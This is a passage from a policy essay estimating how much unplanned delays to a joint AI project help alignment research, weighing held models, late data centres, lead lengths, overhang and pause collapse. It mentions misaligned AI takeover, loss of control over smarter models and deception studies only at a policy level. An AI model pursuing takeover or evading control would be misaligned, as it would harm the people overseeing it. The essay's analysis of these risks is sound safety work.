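If outsiders are only three months behind, the result is 3. The table starts from the same example with a 12-month lead and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Usable months |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Slip of 24 months | 8.4 |
| Capable models available throughout | 8.4 |
| No capable models | 0 |
| Full staffing | 6 |
| Staffing at 35 percent | 2.1 |
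| Lead of 3 months | 3 |
| No lead | 0 |

Giving researchers a model for the whole delay instead of half of it helps as much as doubling the delay, and it takes no extra time. Because the inputs multiply, a delay of any length is wasted if one of them is zero. An understaffed team can also do less than the length of the lead suggests. If outsiders catch up after three months, a team at 70 percent strength can do at most 2.1 months of normal work before then.

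The formula leaves out work on weaker models. Researchers without a capable model can still develop theory, design tests and study the models they have, so zero is too low. The formula also omits what developers learn from deployment, such as the failures that OpenAI's employees noticed only once they were using a model. A project that keeps a model away from users delays such discoveries.

The joint project may not be at the frontier. If a company already has a better model and sells access to it, alignment researchers can study that model. But a delay in the joint project gives them no extra time with it, because the company will release its next model anyway.

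### What limits alignment research

Alignment research needs people, computing power and models as well as time, and a delay helps little if any of the others is scarcer than time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the bottleneck today is human researchers, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a test of whether AI agents could help with an open problem, how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the best existing methods and reached 0.23,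 and that agents running on its Claude model then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, or twenty 40-hour weeks.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. A follow-up, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), covers ten kinds of alignment failure and is more encouraging. For one of them, deception, the agents' best method beat experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

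These studies suggest that computing power can replace some calendar time, at least on problems where a program can score each attempt. A project that paused training could give its idle chips to AI researchers and raise its alignment staffing far above normal. Three months at four times the normal staffing would produce 12 months of work, so the formula's limit is too strict for such a project.

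The first study also shows why access to frontier models matters even for work on weak ones. The agents trained small models, with 4 billion and half a billion weights, that anyone can download, but they themselves ran on a frontier model. A project that had no frontier model and could not rent one would lack much of its research workforce, as well as a frontier model to study.

AI systems that do research are less helpful when nobody can easily check their answers. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a safety-minded company with a small lead. The plan assumes that above a certain level of capability, smarter AI systems would not speed up the work. The company would have to hold them back until people understood their results well enough to trust them, and that takes calendar time. Joe Carlsmith also argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of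 safety* that time still matters when AI does most of the research. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Others expect alignment research to need far more time than any accidental delay would provide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think it could take decades of dedicated research before developers can safely continue. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for such a halt, to last until superintelligence can be built safely.

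Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment research is limited mainly by human intelligence. They would use a halt to make people smarter and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects the enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on altering biological brains. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a one-year delay would barely help alignment research, even with good models and a full staff.

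### A late data centre and a held model

Opening a data centre three months late shortens a project's lead as much as holding a finished model for three months, but only the hold gives alignment researchers that time to study the new model.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds this difference into a model of when to launch AGI. In the model, safety research makes only moderate progress before AGI exists, because nobody knows exactly which system it will have to work on. Once developers have the system, researchers get what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall": very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. They then run out of easy problems, and progress returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

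In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months to a few years once AGI exists, when alignment research is more productive. Sometimes it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach that period sooner. A late data centre lengthens the less productive period before it. However, Bostrom assumes the rates of progress, and nobody can measure them until such a system exists.

Some invented numbers show how much the timing could matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and alignment research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each month before the model exists and 5 percent each month just afterwards. Three months then reduce the risk to

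late data centre: 20 × 0.99³ ≈ 19.4 percent

held model: 20 × 0.95³ ≈ 17.1 percent

The hold removes almost five times as much risk as the late data centre.

Waiting also does harm, and Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree about how much. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who will keep dying of ordinary causes until a safe superintelligence can help them. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which implies a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 0.6 percent in three months. The late data centre lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points, so by that standard its benefit and harm are roughly equal, while the hold is clearly worthwhile.

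Carlsmith replies that the actual death rate is about 0.75 percent a year and that future generations matter too. For them, the main downside of waiting is the chance of another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, which he puts at about 0.1 percent a year. Both delays are worthwhile with either figure, and Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would probably wait several years. So the two writers agree fairly well about a short hold on a finished model. Their dispute matters more for long or early delays.

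The *Distillation* also recommends pausing late, when models can help the most because they are almost capable enough to take over AI research and safety work from people. The company could instead pause as soon as it might be unable to control smarter models, but the *Distillation* argues that accepting some risk of losing control at that stage would probably be safer overall, because it would leave more time to prepare a safe handover. It concedes that even under this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI may be the most likely outcome.

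A joint project's rules would help determine whether delays came before or after it started training a new model. Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an American project requires a board to approve four steps by a supermajority: starting the main training run, continuing to the next stage of training, letting staff use the model, and giving it access to more systems. If the board blocks the training run, researchers have only the previous model. If it blocks any of the later steps, they have the new one.

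Alignment researchers also need permission to use the model. In MacAskill's design for Forethought, the project would encrypt its models if it could, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founding members agreed. Four of the nine founders could therefore keep a model encrypted. If they did so during a hold, researchers could not study the model, and the hold would help alignment research little more than a late data centre would.

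### How long a lead lasts

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) links the time available for safety work to political will. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, a US government determined to protect its lead might provide one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. Bostrom likewise puts the current leader's advantage at a few months.

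A joint project that left outsiders free to continue would probably be near the bottom of that range. The *Distillation* advises keeping some of the lead in reserve rather than using it all for a hold, because the AI systems that take over the research will also need time to work safely. With a lead of four months and one month in reserve, the 4.2 usable months in the example would fall to 3.

Restrictions on outsiders would lengthen the lead, but not indefinitely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up after

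log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

It would need about four and a half years with a hundredth of the computing power. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would run fewer experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research.

*AI 2040*, the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's call for a verified slowdown, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that inspectors would locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

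Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips could catch up in about four years. This differs from the AI Futures Project's estimate partly because the two have different endpoints. Carlsmith estimates when a secret project could match a leader that has stopped, while the AI Futures Project estimates when it could go on to improve itself explosively. But a secret project with few chips could also run few experiments, which would slow its progress on algorithms, and nobody knows by how much. An estimate of the lead under a treaty could easily be wrong by several years.

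Giving alignment researchers more access to a model can also shorten a project's lead. Carlsmith points out that experts often cannot judge a model's safety without knowing how its developers built it. If some of those experts come from rival countries, what they learn may reach hidden projects there. A joint project would have this problem with its own members. It could keep its lead for longer by restricting the model to a few trusted researchers, or it could let many people study the model and accept more leaks.

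### The case for unplanned delay

The simplest argument for unplanned delay is that alignment research is a young field and should be stronger in a year. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* bases this argument on compound growth. Donors can invest their money, experienced researchers can train new ones, and past results help people choose better projects. The essay estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports a lot of AI safety work, grew by 10 to 25 percent a year in the past.

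If alignment research grew at the same rate, it would have 10 to 25 percent more people and money after a year's delay, even if the project had no new model. This is the best reason to think a late data centre isn't a complete waste. But the field would grow during that year anyway, so the delay helps it catch up with AI development only if it slows progress on frontier models. If rivals keep to METR's trend, their models' time horizons will grow about tenfold in the same year.

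*We're not ready* supports a rougher delay than Bostrom recommends, and would probably favor an American ban on training runs larger than today's, even if enforcement were weak at first and chips and algorithms kept improving. Carlsmith also thinks that limited or temporary restraint can make a meaningful difference. These arguments suggest that a delay can be useful without being perfectly timed. But they concern deliberate limits, which let researchers keep working with the best existing models, so they offer less support for a construction delay that affects only one developer.

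An early delay might be harmless in the unusual case where outsiders make progress mainly by stealing the project's models and methods, because they then slow down whenever the project does. The *Distillation* notes that a slowdown in this case is "basically free", even well before the most capable models exist. A late data centre would then do less harm, but only because the project had failed to protect its secrets.

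### Catching up and falling apart

Bostrom gives the fullest list of ways a pause could backfire, and several apply to unplanned delays. If the pause comes too early, people may decide that it achieved nothing and refuse another one when it would help. Paperwork may crowd out real work on safety. AI companies and their supporters may also push back by reducing safety researchers' funding and influence.

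In a joint project, this problem would most likely take the form of pressure to catch up. Suppose the baseline allows three months to test a finished model. The data centre opens a year late, and the members, who have been paying staff all year, tell the managers to recover some of the lost time. Construction is over, so the managers cut testing to one month. The project is still 10 months late, but its alignment researchers have lost two of the three months in which they could have learned the most.

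A delay can therefore leave alignment research worse off than no delay, which the formula cannot show because its result never falls below zero. If managers halve the alignment team for a year to pay for a late data centre, the team loses six months of normal work. If outsiders continue at full speed, the delay adds no time to offset that loss. A reserved budget like the one in the European plan would prevent such a cut.

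A long delay also gives members more time to leave. *Introducing Plan A* treats the collapse of an agreement as the main danger of going too slowly. Russia and the United States kept up nuclear arms treaties for decades, but the last one broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Carlsmith has a similar worry about changes of government and doubts that countries could keep up a pause for decades. He still thinks a pause of a few years would be worth having, because he expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

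The most disputed objection is that delay leads to a sudden jump. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the delay, so developers can train a much more powerful model as soon as it ends. Researchers call this an overhang. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the same chips achieve eight times as much after two years. Developers might then skip the models in between, and alignment researchers would never get to study them.

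According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, progress will be faster after a limit on training only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can return to roughly where they would have been without it. A government could prevent a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. A reply to the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* questions the second condition, suggesting that progress may catch up only gradually and in part, so that powerful AI still arrives later than it would have.

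*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* (Heninger, 2023) looked for precedents for overhang and found none. A response published by AI Impacts argues that AI may differ because most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that the delay is a direct effect of a pause and the rebound only an indirect one. It concludes that people should assume the delay matters more unless they have specific evidence against it.

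That is a reasonable starting point for a limit on every developer, but a late data centre comes closer to meeting AI Impacts' two conditions. It opens on a particular day, and the project can fill it with the newest chips and use any algorithms others have published during the delay. Managers under pressure would be tempted to begin with the largest model they could train. They could avoid the jump by first training a smaller model and giving alignment researchers time to study it, but that would delay the project further.

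### The conditions in earlier projects

Of the earlier projects, CERN's collider came closest to meeting all three conditions when it restarted at half energy. The engineers had a working machine to learn from and money for the repair, and their rival's machine was much weaker. Webb's engineers also had hardware to test, but they spent much of the delay on rework. On the Space Station, NASA used the Russian delay to restore tests it had dropped, but it also took money from research to cover Russian shortfalls. ITER's members had no machine to study during their 18-month argument over where to build the reactor.

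Recent delays in AI vary just as widely in how much they helped alignment research. During OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, the company had capable models to examine and prioritized restarting safety and alignment work. EuroHPC's nine-week extension for national budgets gave alignment researchers no similar opportunity, because the gigafactories had no models and the leading American companies were already ahead.
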